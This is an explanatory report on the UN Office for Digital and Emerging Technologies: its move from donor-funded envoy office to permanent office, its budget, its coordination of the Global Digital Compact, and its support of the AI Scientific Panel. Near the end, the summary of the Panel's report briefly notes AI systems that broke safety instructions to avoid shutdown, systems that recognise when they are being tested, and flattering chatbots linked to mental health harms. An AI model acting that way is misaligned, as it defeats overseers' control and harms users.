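# The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies under Amandeep Gill: from technology envoy to permanent office

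## How the technology envoy's post became a permanent UN office

The United Nations Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) is a small office in the UN Secretariat, the civil service that works for the Secretary-General. It advises UN leaders on technology, helps UN agencies work together on digital policy, and gives governments, companies and civic groups a single point of contact. Amandeep Singh Gill, a former Indian ambassador, heads it as an Under-Secretary-General, a rank just below the Deputy Secretary-General. ODET opened on 1 January 2025, replacing the Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, which had relied on donations.

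The change grew out of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on AI and digital cooperation. Digital cooperation is the UN's term for governments, companies, experts and civil society working together on digital policy. UN member states adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broad declaration on development, peace and the reform of global institutions. The Compact is not legally binding, but member states pledged to pursue its five objectives: closing digital divides, spreading the benefits of the digital economy, keeping an open and safe online world that respects human rights, developing responsible data governance that works across borders, and strengthening international governance of AI.

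In paragraph 72 of the Compact, governments asked the Secretary-General to propose an office that would help coordinate digital work across the UN system, "building on and incorporating the activities and resources" of the envoy's office. The proposal had to cover the new office's functions, structure, location, staffing, funding and the renewal of its mandate, according to *Follow-up and review action 10*, a UN page that tracks progress on the request. Governments therefore requested a plan for ODET in September 2024 rather than creating it, and they kept the later decision on whether to fund it.

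### From a line in a strategy to an appointed envoy

Secretary-General António Guterres first raised the idea of a technology envoy in his 2018 strategy on new technologies and said there that he intended to appoint one. The Secretariat gave this history in late 2024 to the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, the expert body that reviews the Secretary-General's budget requests before member states decide on them. The committee included it in *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024), its report on the costs of the Pact.

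The role of such an envoy was at first quite open. In June 2019, the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, a group of outside experts that Guterres had convened, made suggestions in a report called *The Age of Digital Interdependence*. ODET's own history, the United Nations' *About the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies*, quotes them at length. An envoy could identify early the problems that would need international cooperation, coordinate the various players with a light touch, reinforce norms that other forums had agreed, and work with governments, civil society and businesses to support compliance with those norms. Inside the UN, an envoy could coordinate the agencies' technology work, get the organization's technology experts to talk to one another, and advise the Secretary-General. An envoy might also promote partnerships to build digital resources for common use. The panel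 used "could" for nearly every item, presenting them as options.

Guterres adopted some of the panel's proposals in his 2020 Road Map for Digital Cooperation. The envoy would advise the UN's senior leadership on key trends in technology and serve as "advocate and focal point for digital cooperation", giving governments, industry and civil society a first point of contact in the UN system. That description omits the panel's idea of helping to secure compliance with norms. The narrower role has lasted, and three of ODET's five current functions date back to the Road Map.

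Member states gave the project some political backing in September 2020, when they pledged in their declaration on the UN's 75th anniversary to improve digital cooperation. Guterres responded with *Our Common Agenda*, a programme in which he proposed a Global Digital Compact.

Guterres appointed the first envoy in 2021. In 2021 and 2022, the envoy's office worked mainly on the Road Map, whose implementation the envoy was to coordinate across the UN. As part of this work, the office and the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs surveyed more than 40 UN entities about their digital activities in November 2021 and received over 500 submissions. The two UN accounts contain little else about the period before Guterres appointed Gill in June 2022. The Advisory Committee's report does not name the first envoy, and ODET's history does not mention any envoy before Gill.

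Gill had been executive director of the High-level Panel's secretariat in 2018 and 2019, leading the staff who supported the report that sketched the envoy's role. Before that, he was India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva from 2016 to 2018. According to the United Nations' *Leadership* page, he has a doctorate from King's College London and was on *TIME* magazine's 2024 list of the 100 most influential people in AI. He also sat on the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI. Under him, the envoy's office shifted its focus to the Compact and supported a May 2023 policy brief in which Guterres mapped the UN's existing digital forums and noted where they overlapped or left gaps. When ODET opened, Gill stayed on with a new title, Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

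### The envoy's office in November 2024

The office was very small for one with a mandate across the whole UN system. The United Nations report reproduces a staff list that the Secretariat gave the Advisory Committee, which shows eleven positions as of 30 November 2024, two of them vacant. Three of the nine staff were Junior Professional Officers, early-career staff whom governments usually sponsor for a few years. The other six were Gill, four professional staff and one administrative assistant. Donations paid for all six of these jobs, even though Gill was one of the UN's most senior officials.

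Between January 2021 and 20 November 2024, the office received $5,271,782 in voluntary contributions from governments, foundations and other donors. The two largest donors were the European Union, which gave $1,794,475, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American philanthropy that funds work on AI and data, which gave $1,500,000. A UN trust fund for digital cooperation gave $583,938 and Japan gave $321,197. Smaller amounts came from UNICEF, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the Gates Foundation and the organisation of French-speaking countries.

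The two largest donors therefore provided about 62 per cent of the printed total. Their share may have been 66 per cent, because the nine contributions in the table add up to only $5,001,781, some $270,000 less than that total. The office could have lost around a third of its income if either the donor in Brussels or the American foundation had withdrawn. This dependence explains why the office's leaders would want a different source of money, though the figures are no evidence that either donor steered its work.

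### What the Secretary-General asked for

That source was the regular budget, which all member states must pay into on a fixed scale and which the General Assembly approves each year. Guterres asked for $2,691,700 and 16 posts from it for ODET's first year. Six were existing jobs in the envoy's office that would move from voluntary funding to the regular budget. The other ten would be new, including a director to serve under Gill. The plan divided the posts among three units.

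| Unit and location | Conversions | New posts |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Under-Secretary-General, New York | 3 | 3 |
| UN System Coordination Unit, Geneva | 1 | 2 |
| Policy, Research and Support Section, mostly New York | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 6 | 10 |

The first-year estimate understated the plan's cost because UN budget officials assume that new posts will be vacant for part of their first year. They therefore charged only half the cost of the ten new posts. The estimate for 2026 rose to $3,436,900.

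In return the office would perform five functions, which the UN set out again in the press release that announced the change, the United Nations' *A new UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* (2025):

- to serve as advocate and focal point for digital cooperation
- to facilitate policy dialogue on digital and emerging technologies among governments and other stakeholders
- to advise senior UN leaders on technology trends
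- to strengthen coordination on these technologies within and across the UN system
- to support the follow-up and implementation of the Compact

The first three continued the work of the envoy's office. The last two were additions, though coordination was not entirely new, since the first envoy's job had included coordinating work on the Road Map.

The Advisory Committee asked what the office would add to a UN system in which a dozen bodies, from the International Telecommunication Union to the World Health Organization, already dealt with digital matters. The Secretariat replied that none of them had a mandate broad enough to coordinate work on the Compact or to represent the UN on it. ODET would be an "honest broker" among the agencies, with no authority over them. The Secretariat said the office would remain the first point of contact for smaller delegations and give developing countries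 more targeted advice. It wanted posts in Geneva because many of the agencies have a presence there. It also argued that the matter was urgent because the Compact set early deadlines, including one for a report in 2025 on ways to pay for AI capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills and resources to use AI.

### Why the Advisory Committee said no to ten posts

The committee accepted the office and the six conversions but advised against all the new posts "at this stage". It gave three reasons in the United Nations report. It thought the Secretariat had not properly explained what the extra staff would do in the Policy, Research and Support Section, which was to grow from two posts to seven. It also wanted a full map of the UN's existing coordination bodies first, so that ODET would not duplicate them. Finally, it saw a need for staff in the UN's regional economic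 commissions, but the Secretary-General had placed every post in New York or Geneva. Some delegations had asked for a presence in the global South during the consultations. The committee therefore proposed a phased start, in which the office would begin with the six converted posts and the Secretary-General would present a reassessed structure in the next budget.

The committee also cut the money for consultants and travel by 10 per cent each and told the new office to rely more on its own staff and virtual meetings.

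In the same report, the committee also cut a request for 22 new posts in the UN's political affairs department to seven, for much the same reasons. Its case against ODET's policy section looks sound, since half of the office's new posts were going to that section, whose purpose the Secretariat had explained least. Its case against the coordination posts is weaker, because it wanted a clearer account of how ODET would coordinate the UN system, yet its advice left the unit responsible for coordination with one person.

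### What the General Assembly decided

The request then went to the Fifth Committee, the General Assembly committee in which all member states negotiate the UN budget. The American delegate said he deeply regretted that it had arrived so late in the session, but he did not want to postpone the matter. The British delegate was disappointed by the scale of the Advisory Committee's recommended cuts. Both were speaking of the Pact as a whole. In the official summary of the meeting, the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Delegates Support Proposed Funding to Implement Pact for Future*, no delegate argues specifically for ODET's ten posts.

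On 24 December 2024 member states accepted the Advisory Committee's recommendations. The draft resolution they had negotiated, the United Nations' *Special subjects relating to the proposed programme budget for 2025* (2024), established ODET, converted the six posts from 1 January 2025 and gave the office $1,543,000 for the year, 57 per cent of what Guterres had asked for. The office got more than half the money with only six of the 16 posts because the new posts were budgeted for half a year and the conversions included the most expensive post, the Under-Secretary-General's.

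The General Assembly adopted the text as resolution 79/258 the same day, without a vote, according to the United Nations library's record. The 31 December date on the UN's progress page is the date of publication. Nothing of substance changed between the draft and the resolution. The Chinese edition of the adopted text, the United Nations' *与 2025 年拟议方案预算有关的特别专题*, has the same sums and post grades as the draft in its section on the Pact and the Compact.

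The Assembly had little money to spare in any case. It charged ODET's first-year costs to its contingency fund, a reserve for needs that arise after the main budget proposal. By the end of the session, only $614,400 of the fund's $26.9 million for 2025 remained, less than the $1,148,700 of the ODET request that member states turned down.

The seven new posts mentioned in some accounts of the decision went to political affairs, and ODET received none. The UN press release *Fifth Committee Approves $3.72 Billion Budget for 2025* reported that Guterres had asked for $8.5 million to begin carrying out the Pact and had received $2.9 million and seven posts, but it did not say where the posts were going, so readers could easily assume they were ODET's. The $8.5 million request had also covered the Compact, but the release left out the separate $1,719,900 granted for it, which included ODET's money.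 With the Compact included, the Assembly granted about $4.6 million. IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations, repeated the press release's figures.

### What regular funding changed

The main gain was security for a core staff of six. All member states now pay for Gill and five colleagues, so no single donor can end their jobs by declining to renew a grant. The office also has a firmer legal basis. A Secretary-General had created and filled the envoy's post, and a successor could have let it lapse. The General Assembly established ODET, and the office is permanent in the sense that the resolution sets no date for it to close, even though the Compact had asked for a proposal on renewing the office's mandate.

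The permanent office was no bigger than the envoy's office. The six posts converted to the regular budget match, grade for grade, the six filled positions in the envoy's office that were not held by Junior Professional Officers. The regular budget did not include the three junior officers' positions or the two vacant ones. Funding rose modestly, from roughly $1.3 million a year in donations to $1,543,000 for 2025, about 0.04 percent of the UN's regular budget.

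Regular budget funding also has weaknesses. The Assembly approves it one year at a time, so any second phase of the office's start depended on the budgets for 2026 and 2027. Governments also do not always pay what they owe. In another part of resolution 79/258, on the UN's political missions, member states expressed deep concern about the damage that withheld contributions were doing to the organisation.

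ODET still needed donors to pay for anything beyond its six posts and a small allowance for travel, consultants and equipment. The Secretariat told the Advisory Committee that it would settle with each government that had a funding agreement whether to continue or end it, and that it had not counted on any of the agreements continuing. The new office would then seek new voluntary contributions to supplement its regular income.

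## How the office helps carry out the Global Digital Compact

With six regular posts, ODET is too small to connect schools to the internet or train thousands of officials to use AI. Governments and other outside parties lead about 80 per cent of the Compact's commitments, according to the UN Working Group on Digital Technologies' *GDC Implementation Map*, a draft plan that UN agencies drew up in July 2025. The agencies support that work and lead on most of the rest. ODET coordinates these efforts through what the Secretariat called "horizontal facilitation and not hierarchical oversight". It calls meetings, collects information and arranges joint projects, while each agency stays in charge of its own programmes.

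### The agencies and groups already at work

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) works on connectivity and technical standards. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, works on the ethics of AI. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) helps governments build digital services, and UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) covers e-commerce and the digital economy. These agencies and many others already met in coordination groups, which the Secretariat listed in its answers for the UN report on the Pact's costs.

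| Group | Founded | Members | Secretariat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief Executives Board | 1946 | Heads of the UN and its agencies, funds and programmes | Its own |
| High-level Committee on Programmes | 2000 | Senior programme staff of the Board's members | None listed |
| UN Group on the Information Society (UNGIS) | 2006 | 39 agencies | ITU, with others in rotation |
| Task team on science and technology for development | 2015 | 47 UN entities | UNCTAD and the Department of Economic and Social Affairs |
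| Inter-Agency Working Group on AI | 2020 | Any interested member of the High-level Committee | ITU and UNESCO |

The Secretariat's claim that none of these groups had a broad enough mandate for the Compact was true in a narrow sense. The AI group dealt with one technology, and UNGIS existed to carry out the decisions of the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. But the Compact was less than three months old, so no body could yet have had a mandate for it. The Secretariat had shown that someone needed to be given the work, but not that this required a new office.

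UN agencies have since produced several maps, though no known document directly answers the Advisory Committee's request for a full one. In the *Implementation Map*, they planned to compare existing mechanisms with the Compact's objectives by September 2025 to find gaps. They published mainly an inventory of projects, built on a matrix UNGIS had already made.

The inventory gives an idea of how many UN bodies work on the same digital issues. The UN Working Group on Digital Technologies listed 17 entries from at least ten bodies under a single commitment, on better measures of internet access. UNDP alone had three, and the regional commissions for Western Asia and for Latin America each had an observatory of digital development. The agencies did not indicate which entries overlapped or whether any could be merged. The Advisory Committee had asked about coordination groups rather than projects,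 but it too was concerned with overlap and possible mergers.

### How ODET gets agencies to cooperate

ODET works mainly through the Working Group on Digital Technologies, which it leads with ITU. The group had more than 35 UN entities as members by November 2025, according to *The Global Digital Compact Year 1*, a set of slides that ODET showed governments. It holds monthly meetings and quarterly reviews at senior level, according to the United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 7*. It is the agencies' sixth coordination group, in addition to the five in the Secretariat's list, but it expires in 2027.

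The group sorts the Compact's paragraphs into two kinds, according to an Internet Governance Forum document. Most set goals for governments, and UN agencies can help by providing research, coordination and contacts. In the others, governments gave the UN system a specific job. ODET's slides list 13 milestones under "lead" and 58 under "support".

The office also relies on the Secretary-General's authority. He chairs a steering committee that operates alongside the working group, and his Executive Office runs the internal system for tracking progress. An agency that ignores ODET may therefore have to explain a missed milestone to ODET's superiors.

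Agencies also have a financial reason to cooperate, because the Digital Cooperation Fund pays for joint projects by ODET, UNDP, the UN's housing agency and two other UN bodies. Gill chairs the fund's steering committee. Twelve donors had committed $8.6 million by March 2026, according to the fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). That is more than five times ODET's regular budget for 2025, but the commitments go back to November 2023 and several organisations share the money.

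### Tracking, endorsements and the portal

For each action that the UN leads or supports, it publishes a page listing the responsible agencies, a deadline and a status. The status is the UN's own assessment, and a milestone can be modest. For example, the milestone for the implementation map, given in the United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 9*, was just to publish the map.

Companies, civic groups and individuals can endorse the Compact, and ODET keeps the list of endorsers. By the end of 2024 they came from 93 countries, according to the United Nations list. The target was 1,000 endorsements by the end of 2025, and ODET reported just over 600 that November. The United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 3* describes the target as "in progress" and gives no final count. Reaching the target would have shown little about implementation, since the list mixes established campaign groups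 with small consultancies and private individuals.

The UN Digital Cooperation Portal is a public database of projects related to the Compact. UNCTAD's *UN launches new portal for digital cooperation* announced its launch for 4 December 2025. Users can search the portal for partners and check activity under each of the five objectives. More than 15 UN entities present their work there, and UN ODET's homepage gave a total of 2,426 initiatives in late October 2026. Digital Watch's *Advancing global digital cooperation and AI innovation across the UN system* explains that contributors submit entries voluntarily. The total therefore depends heavily on who submits them.

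The portal resembles two older UN databases. ITU runs a stocktaking database for the World Summit process, and UNGIS has kept a repository since about 2009 to help agencies avoid duplication and find partners. Two months after the portal opened, UNGIS members were asked to update their entries in the repository (UNGIS, 2026). An agency can now register a new digital project in at least three UN databases.

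### Digital Cooperation Day

ODET holds UN Digital Cooperation Day in New York during the General Assembly's high-level week. The first took place on 22 September 2025, a year after governments adopted the Compact. The second, on 21 September 2026, focused on AI and included the launch of a planning tool, the Blueprint for National AI Strategies. ODET designed the tool to take a government from a first mandate to a costed strategy, according to UN ODET's *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*. Lesotho was the first country to use it, starting with how to get computing power when energy and water are scarce.

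UNDP and ITU hosted a separate digital event in New York that same evening. *Digital@UNGA 2026* (Roberts, Zakhozhyi and Lao, 2026) describes it as the fourth of its kind. The two programmes shared a speaker, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and the timing may have suited visitors who wanted to attend both. Still, the two agencies had convened a single digital day with the envoy's office before the 2024 summit, and ITU co-leads the working group with ODET.

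### Digital public infrastructure

ODET's closest partnership with another agency is its work with UNDP on digital public infrastructure, the shared systems, such as digital identity and payments, that many services depend on. A badly designed identity system can shut people out of welfare payments or make surveillance easier. The two therefore wrote safeguards for governments, first issued in 2024. Version 2.0, released in September 2025, includes more than 250 good practices, each tied to a measurable outcome, and a public tracker.

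The Digital Cooperation Fund reported that nine countries were applying the safeguards and 16 more had asked for help. Elsewhere in the same report, it overstated use by describing all 25 as "now building against the Framework". The nine countries' use of the safeguards is the most concrete sign among these tools that governments have taken up something the office helped to make, though the Fund gives no evidence yet of what changed for the people who use the systems.

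The safeguards team was seeking $4 million for its work in 2026. That July, UN ODET announced in *News and Resources* that it would work with the African Telecommunications Union to speed up digital infrastructure and AI training across Africa.

### Paragraph 63: from a report to a $3 billion proposal

In paragraph 63 of the Compact, governments asked the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to fund AI capacity-building, taking into account his High-level Advisory Body on AI's earlier proposal for a Global Fund on AI. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* names ODET as the lead entity and sets a deadline of 25 September 2025.

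The UN Secretary-General's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), dated 2 July, arrived in good time. It compares the need for funding with the supply, then discusses the options. The aim was to bring every country up to a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. ODET had done what governments asked and the UN marked the milestone as completed, but no country had yet received any money as a result.

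In a speech at the AI summit in India in February 2026, published by the United Nations, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for a proposed fund to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power. He also welcomed the response to a second proposal, a network through which centres in different countries would share expertise and training. By the middle of the year, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. Guterres was then still promising to present recommendations for the fund.

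In September 2026 the fund was still a proposal, and there is no known public record of any pledges to it or spending from it. The $8.6 million in the Digital Cooperation Fund is separate money for other projects. The network was further along, but nominations only show which centres could take part, not how many officials they have trained.

ODET's documented contribution to this work is the 2025 report. The office can keep the subject on the agenda and offer tools such as the Blueprint, but governments, companies and foundations will decide whether to pay. Other UN bodies also work in this area. In December 2025 governments asked the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which ITU and UNESCO support, to map the UN's AI training programmes, fill the gaps and report to the first Dialogue in 2026.

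### The fear of centralisation

Some critics of the Compact worried more about control than duplication. In July 2024, while governments were still negotiating the text, internet pioneers including Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee published an open letter to Guterres and Gill. They warned that parts of the draft could lead to more centralised governance of the internet. Engineers, companies and civic groups had long shaped the network alongside governments, and the signatories did not want governments to take over that work through the UN.

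The Secretariat addressed the same worry in December, when it told the Advisory Committee that the Compact "does not pursue centralized digital cooperation" and recognises how widely digital work is spread. Consistent with this, ODET has so far gained no power over internet standards, domain names or other UN agencies, and its most visible tools are voluntary.

That did not win over the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, which announced in its *Global Digital Compact (GDC) Endorsement Decision* that it would not endorse the Compact. The Secretariat's answer also did not address a milder complaint, that even a weak new body can draw meetings, staff and money away from older ones. Speakers at a session on the Compact and the World Summit process, covered in Digital Watch's *Bridging Visions*, warned against parallel mechanisms at a time when the UN was short of money.

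### What governments decided in December 2025

The World Summit process was the obvious rival, with its own annual forum and its own themes, called action lines, each assigned to UN agencies. It had also produced the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly meeting where governments, companies, engineers and civic groups discuss internet policy without making binding decisions. In 2025 the UN's Economic and Social Council recommended that the agencies build the Compact's commitments into this older structure, according to CADE's *ECOSOC adopts CSTD draft resolution on WSIS outcomes implementation*.

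The Council had wanted a joint road map to "integrate" the Compact into the World Summit structure. The General Assembly took a softer line when it completed its 20-year review of the summit on 17 December 2025. In its *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly*, governments asked for a road map that would "strengthen coherence" between the two. Both processes would continue, and the agencies would have to coordinate them.

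Governments noted that ODET existed to facilitate coordination across the UN system, "working closely with existing mechanisms". They also called for a stronger UNGIS as the inter-agency mechanism for coordinating programmes "on digital matters", and gave it the job of writing the road map. This gave UNGIS a broader role than the Secretariat had described a year earlier. UNCTAD chaired UNGIS in 2025–2026, with ITU, UNESCO, UNDP and the regional commission for Western Asia as vice-chairs. ODET took part in the group's February 2026 meeting but held none of these posts.

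The Assembly also made the Internet Governance Forum permanent, whereas governments had previously renewed its mandate for fixed periods. Its secretariat stayed in the Department of Economic and Social Affairs. This was the clearest reassurance so far for those who feared that ODET would absorb the older forums, although governments left the Forum's long-term funding to a later proposal.

The road map reached the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development in April 2026. According to a presentation by UNGIS (2026), it included an annex on existing coordination mechanisms, which made the road map the closest thing to the map the Advisory Committee had wanted 16 months earlier. Governments thanked the drafters and made further requests. Italy, speaking for the European Union, wanted the agencies to move "from mapping to implementation" and to use the more detailed plans due in 2027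 to point out gaps and overlaps. Switzerland and the United Kingdom asked for timelines and measurable results. Austria called coordination between UNGIS and ODET's working group essential, which suggests that the two groups had not yet settled how to work together.

According to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development's *Consultation on the Joint Implementation Road Map by UNGIS* (2026), Portugal thought the draft road map gave parts of the World Summit structure a more central place than governments had agreed. ODET's representative supported working together but pressed for a wider view that included forums outside that structure, and admitted that it was hard to know where a list of relevant UN meetings should stop.

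### The argument over the 2027 review

Governments will review the Compact at a high-level meeting of the General Assembly in 2027, working from a progress report by the Secretary-General. They have encouraged using the meeting to examine how well the Compact and the World Summit process fit together. The President of the General Assembly appoints the diplomats who will lead the preparations and define their scope.

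In *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, published that September, Schoemaker (2026) argued for a review with a wide scope. He heads work on digital and frontier technologies at a UN University research centre. He thought a narrow review would check the Compact's own paragraphs but miss the institutions growing up around it, such as the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China and 28 other members founded in Shanghai in July 2026, and Pax Silica, an American-led effort on the AI supply chain. Such groups choose their own members, and poor countries outside them have no say in their decisions, whereas every country has a seat in the General Assembly. He also proposed that countries review one another's digital policies, as they already do on human rights, and that the UN pay for small delegations to take part.

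Schoemaker is right that a seat is worth little to a government that cannot afford to send an expert. But the countries behind those outside groups have no duty to answer to a UN review, and a debate about all of AI governance could easily distract from checking whether UN agencies did what they promised under the Compact. The narrow exercise he finds inadequate is the one most likely to test the record of ODET and its partners. It also has a practical deadline, because the working group's terms expire in 2027 and the agencies will have to renew the group, merge it with UNGIS or let it close.

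## The office's part in the AI scientific panel and the global dialogue

In the Compact, governments also agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. The Panel is a group of 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI, and the Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civic groups. ODET coordinates the Panel's secretariat, the staff who organise its work. It has had a smaller part in the Dialogue, behind ITU and UNESCO.

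### What the Advisory Body proposed

The ideas for the scientific panel and the global dialogue came from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that Guterres convened in 2023. The envoy's office supported its work, and Gill was a member. According to UN ODET, the group met in Geneva and Singapore in the first half of 2024 and published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September, with seven recommendations. These included an international scientific panel, a policy dialogue at the UN and a small AI office in the Secretariat.

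Governments adopted the Compact three days later, with the panel and the dialogue in it, so negotiators must have known about both ideas well before the final report came out. Governments did not create a dedicated AI office, which could have supported both the panel and the dialogue, so they had to decide who would do that work. ODET is the nearest equivalent, though AI is only part of its job, and some governments did not want to give it the work.

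### The rules in resolution 79/325

Costa Rica and Spain led the 2025 talks on the details of the panel and the dialogue, and the General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution by consensus on 26 August. Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), covers only non-military AI.

The Panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends a list of candidates after a public call, and the General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

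The Panel reviews existing research. Each year it must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report, which means the Panel can tell governments what the evidence is but not what to do about it. It can also publish shorter thematic briefs. Its co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views, but governments do not approve the text.

The Dialogue lasts up to two days, alternates between Geneva and New York, and takes place alongside an existing UN meeting. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each Dialogue, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They pick the main topics and write a summary. Governments listed seven subjects for discussion: safe and trustworthy AI, gaps in capacity, the wider effects of AI on society, the compatibility of different countries' approaches, human rights,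 transparency and human oversight, and open-source software, data and models.

### How ODET lost its place in the text

Negotiators removed ITU, UNESCO and ODET from the secretariat clause of the draft resolution on 4 June 2025, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). In the final text, governments asked the Secretary-General to arrange suitable support "within existing resources and mandates" by drawing on the whole UN system, including the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI.

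Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, wrote in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that UN agencies were competing for shrinking donor funds, and that some lobbied governments to strengthen their own mandates at other agencies' expense. He said governments were unwilling to give the secretariat to ODET and preferred to use the expertise of several agencies. They also wanted the UN to handle only administration and logistics, leaving the content and working methods to the experts. This explanation comes from one negotiator, but it fits the changes in the drafts.

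ODET lost a mandate that it could have used to ask for more posts, and the phrase about existing resources meant that governments were offering no new regular funding for the work. But they had left the choice to the Secretary-General, whose special envoy was Gill, so ODET could still get the work.

The clause on the Dialogue's intended outcome changed even more often. In the second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, negotiators planned only a chapter on AI governance in the 2027 review of the Compact. Three weeks later they were considering a full General Assembly resolution on the subject, which proved contentious. By mid-July the proposed resolution had become a negotiated declaration, and in August they weakened it again, as CADE recounted in *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*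 (2025).

Only a co-chairs' summary after each Dialogue and one round of consultations remained. In 2027, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will consult governments to "agree on common understandings" on priorities for AI governance, as an input to the review, so governments still have some bargaining to do. The weaker outcome left ODET with less follow-up work. The Compact had given the UN system a list of tasks that the office could coordinate and track, but a summary by two ambassadors does not commit anyone to act.

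### Choosing the members

Guterres opened the call for candidates on 25 September 2025 and closed it on 31 October. More than 2,600 people were considered, according to the United Nations (2026). An early draft had an independent appointment committee selecting the members, but in June negotiators gave that task to the Secretary-General. The news aggregator Particle.news reported in *UN General Assembly Approves 40-Member AI Panel Over U.S. Objection* that ITU, ODET and UNESCO each reviewed the candidates. If so, ODET helped choose the experts whose secretariat it would coordinate, although Guterres decided the final list.

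The consensus of August ended on 12 February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. The General Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" new technologies, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

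Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, regretted the vote and said those countries needed a fair part in shaping AI governance. The American charge of regulation does not match what governments agreed, since the Panel may not prescribe policy and the Dialogue does not negotiate rules. The charge is easier to understand given the earlier drafts, in which some negotiators had wanted much more.

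Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert nominated by Russia, saying he had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank. The General Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so the expert took his seat.

### The first report

The members met for the first time on 3 March and elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. They then held a three-day meeting in Madrid and more than 60 virtual meetings. They published their Preliminary Report on 1 July, and the first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

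The members' central point was that governments face an "evidence dilemma". They need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but may miss their chance to act if they wait until it is conclusive. The members were particularly worried about AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. According to one study that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cited, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. Reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems were lacking. In laboratory tests, some systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems were also getting better at recognising when they were being tested, which makes the tests less trustworthy.

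The members also linked severe mental health incidents, including deaths, to chatbots that flatter users and reinforce their beliefs. They reported that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent. They found that most countries, including many rich ones, lacked the expertise to assess the most capable models. Dozens of governance instruments were already in use, but they were fragmented and people rarely measured whether they worked.

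### Who did the work

Bengio, Ressa and the other members are responsible for these findings, and ODET organised the process. Gill coordinates the Panel's secretariat. Nine of the 21 staff the Panel listed, including Gill, came from ODET, and they handled coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications. That is a large team for an office that opened with six regular posts, though the list doesn't show how much time each person spent on the Panel.

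| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Recommending and appointing Panel members | Guterres, then the General Assembly |
| Deciding the content of the Preliminary Report | The Panel's 40 members |
| Coordinating the Panel's secretariat | ODET |
| Helping with editing and drafting | UN University |
| Serving as rapporteurs for the Panel | ITU, UNESCO, the UN human rights office and two other UN bodies |
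| Coordinating the Dialogue's secretariat | ITU and UNESCO |
| Choosing the Dialogue's main topics and writing its summary | The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia |

Although governments had removed ODET's name from the resolution, ODET ended up coordinating the Panel's secretariat. Governments did get the broader involvement they had asked for, since most of the listed staff came from other parts of the UN. Despite the instruction to work within existing resources, the Panel started out dependent on a few donors, as the old envoy's office had. The secretariat thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropic fund, for contributions without which it said the Panel could not have done its job.

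The Dialogue had a separate joint secretariat of ITU, UNESCO, ODET and the Secretary-General's Executive Office. ITU and UNESCO coordinated it, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the meeting. The opening speeches also suggest that ODET had a smaller role than the two agencies. In the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the opening session, Guterres thanks ITU and UNESCO for running the secretariat while "working closely with" ODET, and both co-chairs credit the two agencies without mentioning Gill's office. ODET and the Digital Cooperation Fund did help find participants from developing countries who needed travel funding.

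### Two days in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, just before ITU's AI summit. More than 3,000 people came, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The organisers received 1,532 written submissions beforehand and grouped the seven subjects in the resolution into four themes.

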